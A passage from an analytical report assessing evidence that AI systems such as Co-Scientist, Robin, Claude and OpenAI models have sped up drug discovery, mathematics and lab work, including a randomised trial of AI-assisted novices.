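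Human experts were less impressed. They ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models on 11 biomedical problems they had set, without knowing which was which. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. The lead is narrow, since the four ranks average 2.5, and Gottweis and colleagues say the sample is too small for reliable conclusions.

The system's judgement of novelty depends heavily on what it can find. When the team gave the reviewing agent already published ideas, it scored their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one. Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it may still rate an idea published behind a paywall as new.

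### Leukaemia drugs

The first laboratory test was of existing drugs that might be repurposed to treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Co-Scientist searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs, and the team showed its 30 highest-ranked suggestions to oncologists, who chose five. Three of them, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, looked best. In three of the four leukaemia cell lines, it reached half its maximum effect at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar, while the non-leukaemia control cells needed much higher concentrations. But in an earlier mid-stage (Phase 2) trial, it had only limited effect in leukaemia patients whose cancer had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it earlier, as part of a patient's first treatment. When the team later asked for a more detailed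 clinical analysis, the system recommended it for frail patients who had already had many treatments, because it avoids a dangerous interaction with common antifungal drugs. That may be an advantage, but these patients resemble those the drug had helped little in the trial.

Cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, lacks the good safety record that makes repurposing attractive. Its maker withdrew it in 2001 after deaths from muscle breakdown.

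In a second test, the team asked the system for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, and gave it no expert feedback. Experts picked the top three candidates, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with stress. Researchers had already explored this protein as a target in the same leukaemia, though not with KIRA6, and Co-Scientist rated the idea moderately novel.

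Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026) reports that KIRA6 killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy cells. That is true of only one of the four leukaemia lines:

| Cell line | Type | KIRA6 needed for half the maximum effect (nanomolar) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
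| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Control, not leukaemia | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

HL-60 needed nearly five times as much KIRA6 as the control cells, and MOLM-13 nearly ten times as much. In a patient with a similar cancer, a dose high enough to stop the leukaemia might do more harm to healthy cells. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that the drug suits primitive, stem-like leukaemias such as KG-1a. This is plausible, but it is based on one sensitive line out of four.

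The team also tested seven drug combinations. In MOLM-13 cells, the drugs mostly strengthened each other's effect. In KG-1a cells, the results were mixed, and some of the drugs worked against each other.

The controls were ordinary for an early screen. The team ran each experiment three times and used a single line of non-leukaemia cells, which can't represent all the healthy tissue that a drug would reach. More seriously, the main paper describes no test of drugs that oncologists chose without Co-Scientist, or of drugs that Co-Scientist ranked lowest. Some cancer drugs inhibit many kinds of dividing cells, so an oncologist choosing without Co-Scientist may have done just as well as three successes out of five. Even if the rate is high, the oncologists who narrowed 30 suggestions to five deserve some of the credit.

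Co-Scientist probably saved scientists some reading. An expert spent less than an hour writing the prompt and about three hours reviewing the output. The scientists involved say the work would otherwise have taken days or weeks.

### Liver scarring

The second test was about liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue that has few treatments. Researchers asked Co-Scientist which epigenetic changes might drive the disease. These are chemical changes that affect gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. One of the researchers, quoted in PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, said the data in the study came from a single prompt.

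*AI Co-Scientist, an agent that generates research hypotheses, aiding drug discovery* reports that experts chose three of the 15 top-ranked proposals. The team tested drugs against the three targets on liver organoids, small pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human cells. Two of the drugs reduced scarring without poisoning the tissue. One of them, vorinostat, is already sold in the US as a cancer drug.

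Organoids contain several types of liver cell, so this is a more realistic test than one on a single cell line, but they have no blood supply or immune system. Patients might also need to take an anti-scarring drug for years, and side effects that are acceptable in a cancer drug could rule that out.

### How bacteria share resistance genes

Co-Scientist's most famous result matched an answer that a human team already had. Certain stretches of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, carry genes for antibiotic resistance and spread with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A cf-PICI makes its own capsid, the shell that holds the DNA, but takes its tail from a phage. The tail attaches to the next bacterium. Most phages can infect only a narrow range of bacteria, yet the same cf-PICIs appear in many species.

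José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London found out why. The capsids can pick up tails from different phages, and each kind of tail gives access to different bacteria. Before the team published this, Penadés asked Co-Scientist the same question. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, with the correct one at the top. The team had needed most of a decade to find the answer, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*.

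Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose a solved problem. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, they point out that confirming an AI's hypothesis can take decades, whereas here they could compare it with the answer immediately. Penadés asked Google whether the system could have seen the unpublished work, and BGR reports that Google said it had no access.

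Even so, much of the answer was already in print. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés said. In 2019 *Hijacking the Hijackers* explained that the wider family of PICIs travels in particles made of phage proteins and often moves between genera of bacteria. In 2023 Penadés's team reported that cf-PICIs take tails from phages to spread, and it included that paper in what it gave Co-Scientist. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues describe the input as "only minimal background information", but it contained the most important clue. The remaining step was to realise that tails from several kinds of phage would let cf-PICIs enter several kinds of bacteria.

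The question also gave the system a hint, because it included the fact that these elements exist across many species and implied that the reason was worth finding. In ordinary research, someone first has to notice such a puzzle and decide that it matters.

Comparing two days with a decade also means comparing a list of guesses with an established result. The team's decade includes the experiments that proved the answer, while Co-Scientist's two days produced five explanations and no way to tell which was true. The relevant comparison is with the time the team took to think of the idea, which the decade figure doesn't separate out.

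There is still a good argument that the system could have saved the team a lot of time. For years the researchers had assumed that a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up tails floating outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it did not start from the same assumption. If the researchers had seen its suggestion at the start, they might have tested it years earlier.

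Co-Scientist rediscovered something people already knew. A rediscovery can be good evidence of ability, especially when the answer was not online, but it adds nothing to what the field knows. One of the other four explanations could turn out to be more valuable. According to BGR, it was new to the scientists, who are now studying it.

### Robin and macular degeneration

FutureHouse's Robin takes on more of the research process than Co-Scientist, because it also analyses the laboratory data and uses the results to choose the next experiment. One of its developers is Andrew White, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, describe how the team used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. *Put the Lab in the Loop* gives more detail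 of the steps:

1. Robin searched the literature and listed ten mechanisms that might contribute to the disease. For each, it drafted an experiment.
2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the experiments in pairs. The winner measured phagocytosis, the process by which a layer of cells behind the retina clears away debris. The hypothesis was that more phagocytosis would protect the eye.
3. Robin proposed 30 drugs that might increase it, and Claude ranked them the same way.
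4. People tested ten drugs on cells and gave Robin the data. Its analysis picked out Y-27632, a laboratory compound that nearly doubled phagocytosis. Y-27632 blocks an enzyme called ROCK.
5. Robin suggested measuring gene activity to find out why. Cells treated with Y-27632 had about three times the usual activity of ABCA1, a gene that helps them get rid of fats.
6. Robin proposed a second set of drugs, and the best of these was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

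In Robin's analysis, ripasudil increased phagocytosis 1.89-fold compared with cells that received only the solvent. People who analysed the same data got 1.75-fold. The agreement suggests that Robin didn't badly misread the results, but it can't reveal a fault in the experiment, because both analyses used the same measurements. The experiment also didn't test whether ripasudil saves sight. The treatment depends on Robin's first hypothesis, that poor clearance drives the disease and that boosting it would help, which can't be tested in a dish of cells over a few days.

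People had a larger role than Rodriques and colleagues suggest when they call the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". Humans chose the disease, reviewed the list of drugs before testing, told Robin what type of analysis to run and decided when a candidate was good enough. They also wrote the manuscript, apart from the main figures.

### Was ripasudil a new idea?

After the first version of the paper came out in 2025, critics pointed to earlier proposals to use ROCK blockers for macular degeneration, including a 2017 review by Yamaguchi and colleagues. Tran's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* quotes the neuroscientist Konrad Kording as saying that anyone in the field would have known this was a meaningful hypothesis. Kording thought the system's value depended on whether its ideas were new.

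FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed these drugs for the dry form of the disease. Its ophthalmologist, Ali Ghareeb, said the dry and wet forms have different genetic risks and diverge as they advance, but both begin with similar changes in the same layer of cells. That makes it a fairly short step to extend a treatment idea from one form to the other. White argued that people can debate how obvious the idea was, but what matters is whether it eventually helps patients.

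White's point is fair for medicine. As far as the team knows, nobody had tested ripasudil for this purpose, and even an obvious drug can't help patients if nobody tries it. But how obvious the drug was matters a great deal when judging acceleration, because if another group would have tried it within a year, Robin brought the result forward by a year at most.

Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine, who wrote a commentary in *Nature* on both systems, observed that their successful hypotheses mostly recombine known facts. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) similarly calls them "largely straightforward hypotheses" that a given drug will work for a given disease. Drug repurposing necessarily produces hypotheses like these, because both the drug and the disease are already known. These tests therefore provide little evidence about whether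 the systems could develop a new theory of a disease.

The later version of Robin's paper makes a more original proposal, that an experimental compound called KL001 could increase phagocytosis by changing the cells' daily rhythm. FutureHouse knows of no earlier proposal of this mechanism, but nobody has given KL001 to a person. Ripasudil is much closer to use as a treatment, which also made it easier for other people to think of.

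### What was timed

The *Nature* paper on Robin, as quoted by Clinical Laboratory International, estimates that the mental work in one round of discovery would take people 872–937 hours and takes Robin less than two. Some accounts describe Robin as 200 times faster than people, but by these estimates it is more than 400 times faster.

Reading accounts for more than half of the total human time. ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) reports that Robin went through 551 papers in about 30 minutes, compared with an estimated 540 hours by hand. That estimate allows nearly an hour per paper. A retina specialist would already know many of the papers and would dismiss others after glancing at the abstract. If the specialist read 50 closely and spent no time on the rest, the human total would fall to about 380–450 hours.

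The human hours are an estimate rather than a measurement from a direct comparison. In a fair trial, retinal specialists would look for a drug candidate in their usual way, and researchers would record the time taken and test the specialists' choice alongside Robin's. The specialists might take three weeks and find an equally good candidate.

The comparison also leaves out the laboratory work. People carried out every experiment by hand, and using AI to choose the experiments does not make cells grow faster. The only duration FutureHouse gives for the whole project is two and a half months, from the first idea for Robin to the submission of the paper. This is quick, especially since it includes building the system, but there is no comparable project without Robin to compare it with. At 40 hours a week, the estimated human thinking time would take one person about five months. Saving that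 much time would be valuable, but it would not make the whole project hundreds of times faster.

### Has anyone else confirmed the results?

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues state that all of Co-Scientist's hypotheses were "subsequently verified through independent in vitro laboratory experiments". But of the eight leukaemia drugs they tested singly and the three fibrosis drugs, five in total had little or no effect. The experiments were also not fully independent, because Yuan Guan, who led the fibrosis study, and Penadés both co-authored the Co-Scientist paper.

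| Hypothesis | Selected for testing | Result in cells or tissue | Repeat by an unconnected laboratory | Evidence in patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, first list | 5 of 30 | 3 worked | None reported | Limited effect of binimetinib in an earlier trial |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, second list | Top 3 | KIRA6 worked | None reported | None |
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | 3 of 15 | 2 worked | None reported | None |
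| Co-Scientist, phage tails | Top 1 of 5 | Imperial team already had the answer | Not a new finding | Not a treatment |
| Robin, macular degeneration | 10, then a second round | Y-27632 and ripasudil worked | None reported | None for this disease |

None of the published accounts describes a test of these treatments in animals either.

On the published evidence, none of these cases is a confirmed discovery, if that means a discovery that was new when a general-purpose model proposed it and an experiment that an unconnected laboratory has since repeated. GPT-5's explanation of the T-cell puzzle and its cloning protocol do not qualify because neither has a reported outside replication. The phage-tail hypothesis has the best experimental support, but it was not new, because that support comes from work the Imperial team had already done without the AI.

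The lack of independent replications is weak evidence that the findings are wrong, because the *Nature* papers are only about half a year old and scientists get little credit for repeating someone else's experiment. The ripasudil result would be a good one to repeat first, because the drug is on sale and the test on cells takes little time. A repeat should use cells from several donors and include other ROCK blockers, to show whether Robin's final choice was any better than similar drugs.

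Google DeepMind's researchers expect a wave of AI-generated ideas and think the biggest question for science funders is how to validate them. If Co-Scientist can produce 30 plausible drugs for a disease overnight, a laboratory that can test only five must leave the other 25 untested. A ranking that reliably put the best drugs first would help that laboratory more than a longer list. Researchers could check whether Co-Scientist's ranking does this by testing some of its low-ranked drugs alongside the top ones.

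### The clinical stages

Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for lung scarring, has got much further. It came from specialised generative AI rather than a general-purpose model, so we will learn little about Gemini or GPT from its success or failure, but it does show how long the clinical stages take. In September 2026 Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test that regulators usually require before approval. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval in another three to four years if things go well, which would mean around 2030.

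Ripasudil could move faster in some respects because doctors already know much about its safety in the eye. It would still need a trial in people with dry macular degeneration, which usually damages sight over years, so researchers would have to follow patients for a long time. Even the full five months of thinking that Robin may have saved would be a small part of such a programme.

A larger gain could come from choosing better drugs. If drugs selected by AI succeed in trials more often than those selected by people, companies will waste fewer years and less of patients' time on failures, even if each trial takes as long as before. Early experiments on cells can't show whether AI's choices will succeed more often. Binimetinib, for example, stopped most of the leukaemia cell lines at a very low concentration, but it had already had disappointing results in patients.

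## Has AI already sped up mathematics and computing research?

A correct proof of an open problem is a finished piece of research, whereas a drug that works on cells still needs years of testing. If the proof passes a proof checker such as Lean, it hardly matters who found it, how many attempts failed first or what the finder stood to gain. In 2025, GPT-5 supplied single steps in proofs that people completed. By the end of 2026, general-purpose models had played a large part in settling two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

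### What a formal check guarantees

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes this as an older, entirely literal kind of software, very different from the statistical models that now write the proofs. A model may produce thousands of faulty arguments, but the kernel should reject them all.

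The kernel can have bugs, though. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof of a few lines that Lean marked as correct. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. A more lasting difficulty is that people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, as with the Purdue agents' proofs.

Mathematicians dealt with both risks when they examined November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the Lean community confirmed within a day that the statement was identical to the definition already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two separately written checkers,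 which are unlikely to share a bug with Lean's own kernel, also accepted the proof.

### First Proof and the zeros of the zeta function

In February, a group of mathematicians released First Proof, ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not published, so no model could find the answers online. OpenAI claimed that an internal model had probably solved six, but later withdrew its claim about one. Its staff had sometimes told the model to retry strategies that looked promising in earlier attempts. Recognising which strategies are worth retrying takes mathematical judgement, so the staff deserve some of the credit for the result.

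On 1 August, OpenAI published ten mathematical results with formal proofs, on problems that had been stuck for at least a decade, and put the total computing cost at about $2,000, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

Nine days later, Anthropic announced progress on the Riemann zeta function. The points where this function equals zero determine how the prime numbers are distributed, and the Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros that matter lie on a single vertical line. Mathematicians had gradually proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line. An unreleased version of Claude raised the proven share to 67.2%.

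Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how this happened. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 helper agents. Two developed the key ideas, 13 contributed to them, 30 looked for new ideas without success, 13 checked the arguments and two helped write the paper. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going".

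Nobody gave Claude a mathematical idea during the run, but it drew heavily on published ideas. Its main step combined recent work by four mathematicians with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. The paper lists Claude as its author, and two Anthropic mathematicians take responsibility for the presentation.

Anthropic didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that a proof was no closer than it had been a week before, but one came a little over three months later.

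### 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes prize problem is to determine whether a fluid flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. Two of the four official versions require a proof that blow-up never occurs. The other two require an example of blow-up, and allow a smooth external force on the fluid.

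Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already found a promising route to such an example. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they stacked infinitely many well-behaved flows so that the total blew up. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough, which the prize rules don't allow. The remaining task was to build a similar stack whose combined force was smooth.

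OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of what its staff and its agents did:

1. On 1 September, staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones, with separate groups of agents for different versions of each problem.
2. They also assigned some easier problems. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had proved blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, with no outside force at all.
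3. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the best target. They moved agents over from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution.
4. They used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched to a newer version of the model partway through.
5. On 5 September, 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

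The proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. The terms in the equations grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

The agents did the mathematics, while people chose the problems, decided which one to concentrate on and moved ideas between groups. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked a combined 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

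The rumour came from the work of Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had been extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method in their own time, and by 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof of blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. OpenAI's run may therefore have brought the Navier–Stokes result forward by only weeks or months. But Buckmaster and Alpöge were also using general-purpose models, and Buckmaster called their progress slow for most of the previous year, so AI as a whole probably saved much more time than OpenAI's run did.

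On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved the stronger result that a Navier–Stokes flow can blow up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also wrote up a proof of blow-up for the Euler equations without a force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the day's results by how well people had understood them. The Euler proof came first because people could read it. Last came the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge had posted the same day.

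### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model. One proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros of the zeta function in a strip of fixed width. Earlier results had ruled them out only in a region that narrows with height. According to the announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge's timeline for the full hypothesis runs from that release to 16 November.

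Alpöge chose the approach. Mathematicians long ago proved an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, relies on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial vanishes at a point, which mathematicians find by taking derivatives. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so it was unclear how to adapt the method to them.

Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a simplified setting and steered Claude towards a similar situation for whole numbers. This led them to theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. A long chain of these could imitate multiplicity, one link at a time. Claude suggested using √*X* links when counting primes up to *X*. Alpöge counts this as one of tens of similar contributions.

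Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since broken the argument into 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of the argument's central ideas as a conflict between divisibility and size. A whole number divisible by a million can't be smaller than a million unless it is zero. Similarly, the proof constructs objects so highly divisible that they should be large, but other estimates show that they are small. This conflict leads to the bounds needed to prove the hypothesis.

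Alpöge gave Claude far more mathematical guidance than Sumner had in August. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that Alpöge admitted to not yet being an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

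### Optimisation and the RSA record

Four days after the Riemann proof, OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to supply shops from several warehouses. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) calls them the two big open problems in optimisation. One of the solutions is an algorithm whose number of steps depends only on the number of variables and limits. Previously known efficient methods take more steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits.

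The other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and the proof checker Lean has verified the proof. The possible plans in an optimization problem form a many-sided shape, and the conjecture held that a fairly short path of edges connects any two of its corners. The popular simplex method searches for the best plan by moving along these edges. Because some shapes have corners with no short path between them, no rule for choosing the next edge can make the simplex method fast on every problem.

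These are major advances in theory, but they won't necessarily make software faster. The October manuscripts included a matrix multiplication method that needs fewer steps for large enough matrices, but *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an assessment that nobody has yet found a case where the method is faster in practice.

An RSA number is the product of two secret primes, and a widely used form of encryption depends on how hard it is to recover them. Anyone can check a claimed answer with one multiplication. The public record for factoring one had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition used the company's agent Devin to factor an 862-bit number on 3 September, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number on 19 September.

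By the usual estimate for the best known method, the work needed to factor a number *N* grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

which makes 896 bits between six and seven times as hard as 829. Better hardware could account for much of that. The agents took existing open-source software and adapted it to run on GPUs, the processors used for AI, and Lu and Weis had idle ones available. The agents' contribution was therefore the programming, and the GPUs supplied the computing power. To measure the value of that programming, someone would have to estimate how long skilled engineers would have taken to adapt the same code. The six-year gap between records is a poor guide, since it doesn't show how many people were trying.

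### How much sooner did the results come?

Earlier forecasts give a rough idea of how much time AI may have saved in proving the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof around 2035. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050.

But on the same day as Alpöge, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof that takes a completely different approach, after almost 12 years of work without AI. Masullo says it isn't fit to submit, but his former doctoral supervisor, Brian Conrad, considers it credible and without major gaps. If Conrad is right, AI may have brought the answer forward by only a year or two. The forecasters presumably didn't know about Masullo's draft, so their dates are weak evidence of when people would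 have succeeded without AI.

The October release is better evidence because it covers so many problems. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 and fully or partly solved 372, or about 9%. If people would have solved 2% of the 4,000 each year, the release would represent more than four years of progress. At 5% a year, it would represent nearly two. These rates are only illustrative, and the model may have solved the problems that people would have solved soonest. Still, it is very unlikely that people were about to solve hundreds of long-standing problems at once.

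OpenAI withdrew three of the October papers, all from a group without Lean proofs. A senior mathematician quoted in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) said one paper was so unintelligible that a journal editor would have thrown it away. OpenAI told reporters that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it didn't release the prompts, and Lean can't check how much help the model had. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating OpenAI's claim as unverified until others can run the model.

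For smaller projects, the people who would have done the work have estimated how long it would have taken without AI. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a test of AlphaEvolve, an AI system, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who worked on the study, thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. At three months each, the 23 improvements would have taken nearly six years of expert work, though no single expert could have covered all the areas involved.

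The closest thing to a timed comparison between AI and people involves a theorem that had already been proved. Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led an effort, funded by a five-year grant, to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Dozens of Claude agents completed the proof in 11 days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The grant's length is a planned time rather than a measured one, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. Buzzard compiled the code himself, but he says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

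AI has therefore already accelerated mathematics if progress means proving theorems sooner. Many mathematicians don't accept that definition.

### The mathematicians' objections

Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened the subject's purpose. They value a hard problem largely for the ideas that people develop while trying to solve it. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Buzzard calls it ridiculous that mathematicians know the Riemann proof is correct but "just don't know what the proof is".

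Tao had described this danger before the Navier–Stokes announcement. In *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*, Tao (2026) imagines a company that solves the problem through an enormous private search but adds almost nothing to mathematics. He also complains that companies rarely disclose failed approaches, although dead ends often lead to later breakthroughs (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*).

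The original code for the Riemann proof ran to about 17 million lines. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a 76,000-line version and a more readable one of about 300,000 lines. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein's account of the ideas already fills 265 pages, though some steps still lack a proof that people can easily follow. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced an extension to a wider family of functions. It relies on three outside results, and people still have to check that the code states these correctly.

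So mathematicians are coming to understand the result after it is proved, but they may still understand it earlier than they would have without AI. The objection would be stronger if they lost interest in a problem once a machine had solved it, but so far the Riemann proof has increased their interest.

The dispute over credit could do more lasting damage. Buckmaster had kept drafts in Codex and asked OpenAI whether its model had learned from them. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the work before it was released, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from his use of its products helped improve its models. OpenAI also acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were the first to prove blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, regards Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa as the heroes of the story.

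Mathematicians have a reason to keep their work secret if a company with millions of dollars of computing power can overtake anyone whose progress becomes known. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* argues that this secrecy would undermine the openness the field depends on. Masullo is already an example, because he avoided AI partly out of concern that a model might reuse his ideas without credit. If mathematicians share ideas later, they could learn more slowly even while proving more theorems.

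Critics also object that companies choose which problems to work on. OpenAI turned to the Millennium problems after hearing that a rival had solved some, and both it and Anthropic have used famous results to promote their models. The October release was much broader, with problems from number theory, geometry and computer science. But the Association for Human Mathematics called the release of so many papers at once a show of power and urged researchers to stop working with OpenAI, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. A company's desire for publicity doesn't make a proof less valid, but choosing problems this way neglects work such as developing new theories, which has no agreed endpoint and is hard to publicize.

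### What other fields have in common with mathematics

Mathematics has three advantages that rarely occur together: the question is often already stated exactly, a computer can check the answer, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Claude's first 650 ideas about the zeta function all failed, but Anthropic lost very little. If each idea had needed a two-week experiment on cells, testing them one after another would have taken 25 years.

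Factoring and algorithm design have all three advantages, and theoretical physics has some of them. People could check the gluon formula by hand, for example, but no proof can show that a theory describes the real world. In biology, even the question is often vague, and the answer depends on living material, which takes time to grow.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability to solve such problems doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Even much of computing research may be out of reach of these methods. Testing whether one way of training a model is better than another requires well-designed experiments and judgement about what they show, neither of which a proof checker can provide. Agents did this kind of work badly in the shadow evaluations.

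## What do randomised trials find?

We can only guess when people would have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI. When many people attempt similar tasks, researchers can estimate AI's effect more reliably by randomly choosing who may use it. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in skill, motivation and even traits nobody thought to measure. The group without AI then shows roughly how the other group would have done without it.

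When the outcome is success or failure, researchers often report a risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. If 30 of 100 people succeed with AI and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the risk ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Because chance might have put more of the able people in one group, researchers also give a 95% interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Here it runs from about 0.9 to 2.5, so AI may have made no difference, or may have more than doubled the success rate. With ten times as many people and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 1.3 to 1.8.

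### Novices in a wet lab

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest trial in a wet lab, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. From June to August 2025, they worked four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. Half could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

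The trial mainly aimed to test whether AI helps untrained people do biology that someone could misuse. Its three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants got goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more completions in the AI group would have given it the higher completion rate. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

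When Active Site planned the trial, it expected far more people to succeed, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A trial of 153 people would probably have been enough to detect that gap. At the actual success rate without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

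The individual tasks are more informative because more people completed them. In cell culture (growing cells and keeping them alive), 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 6% of the time. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%. But this comparison loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because AI might have affected who kept attending.

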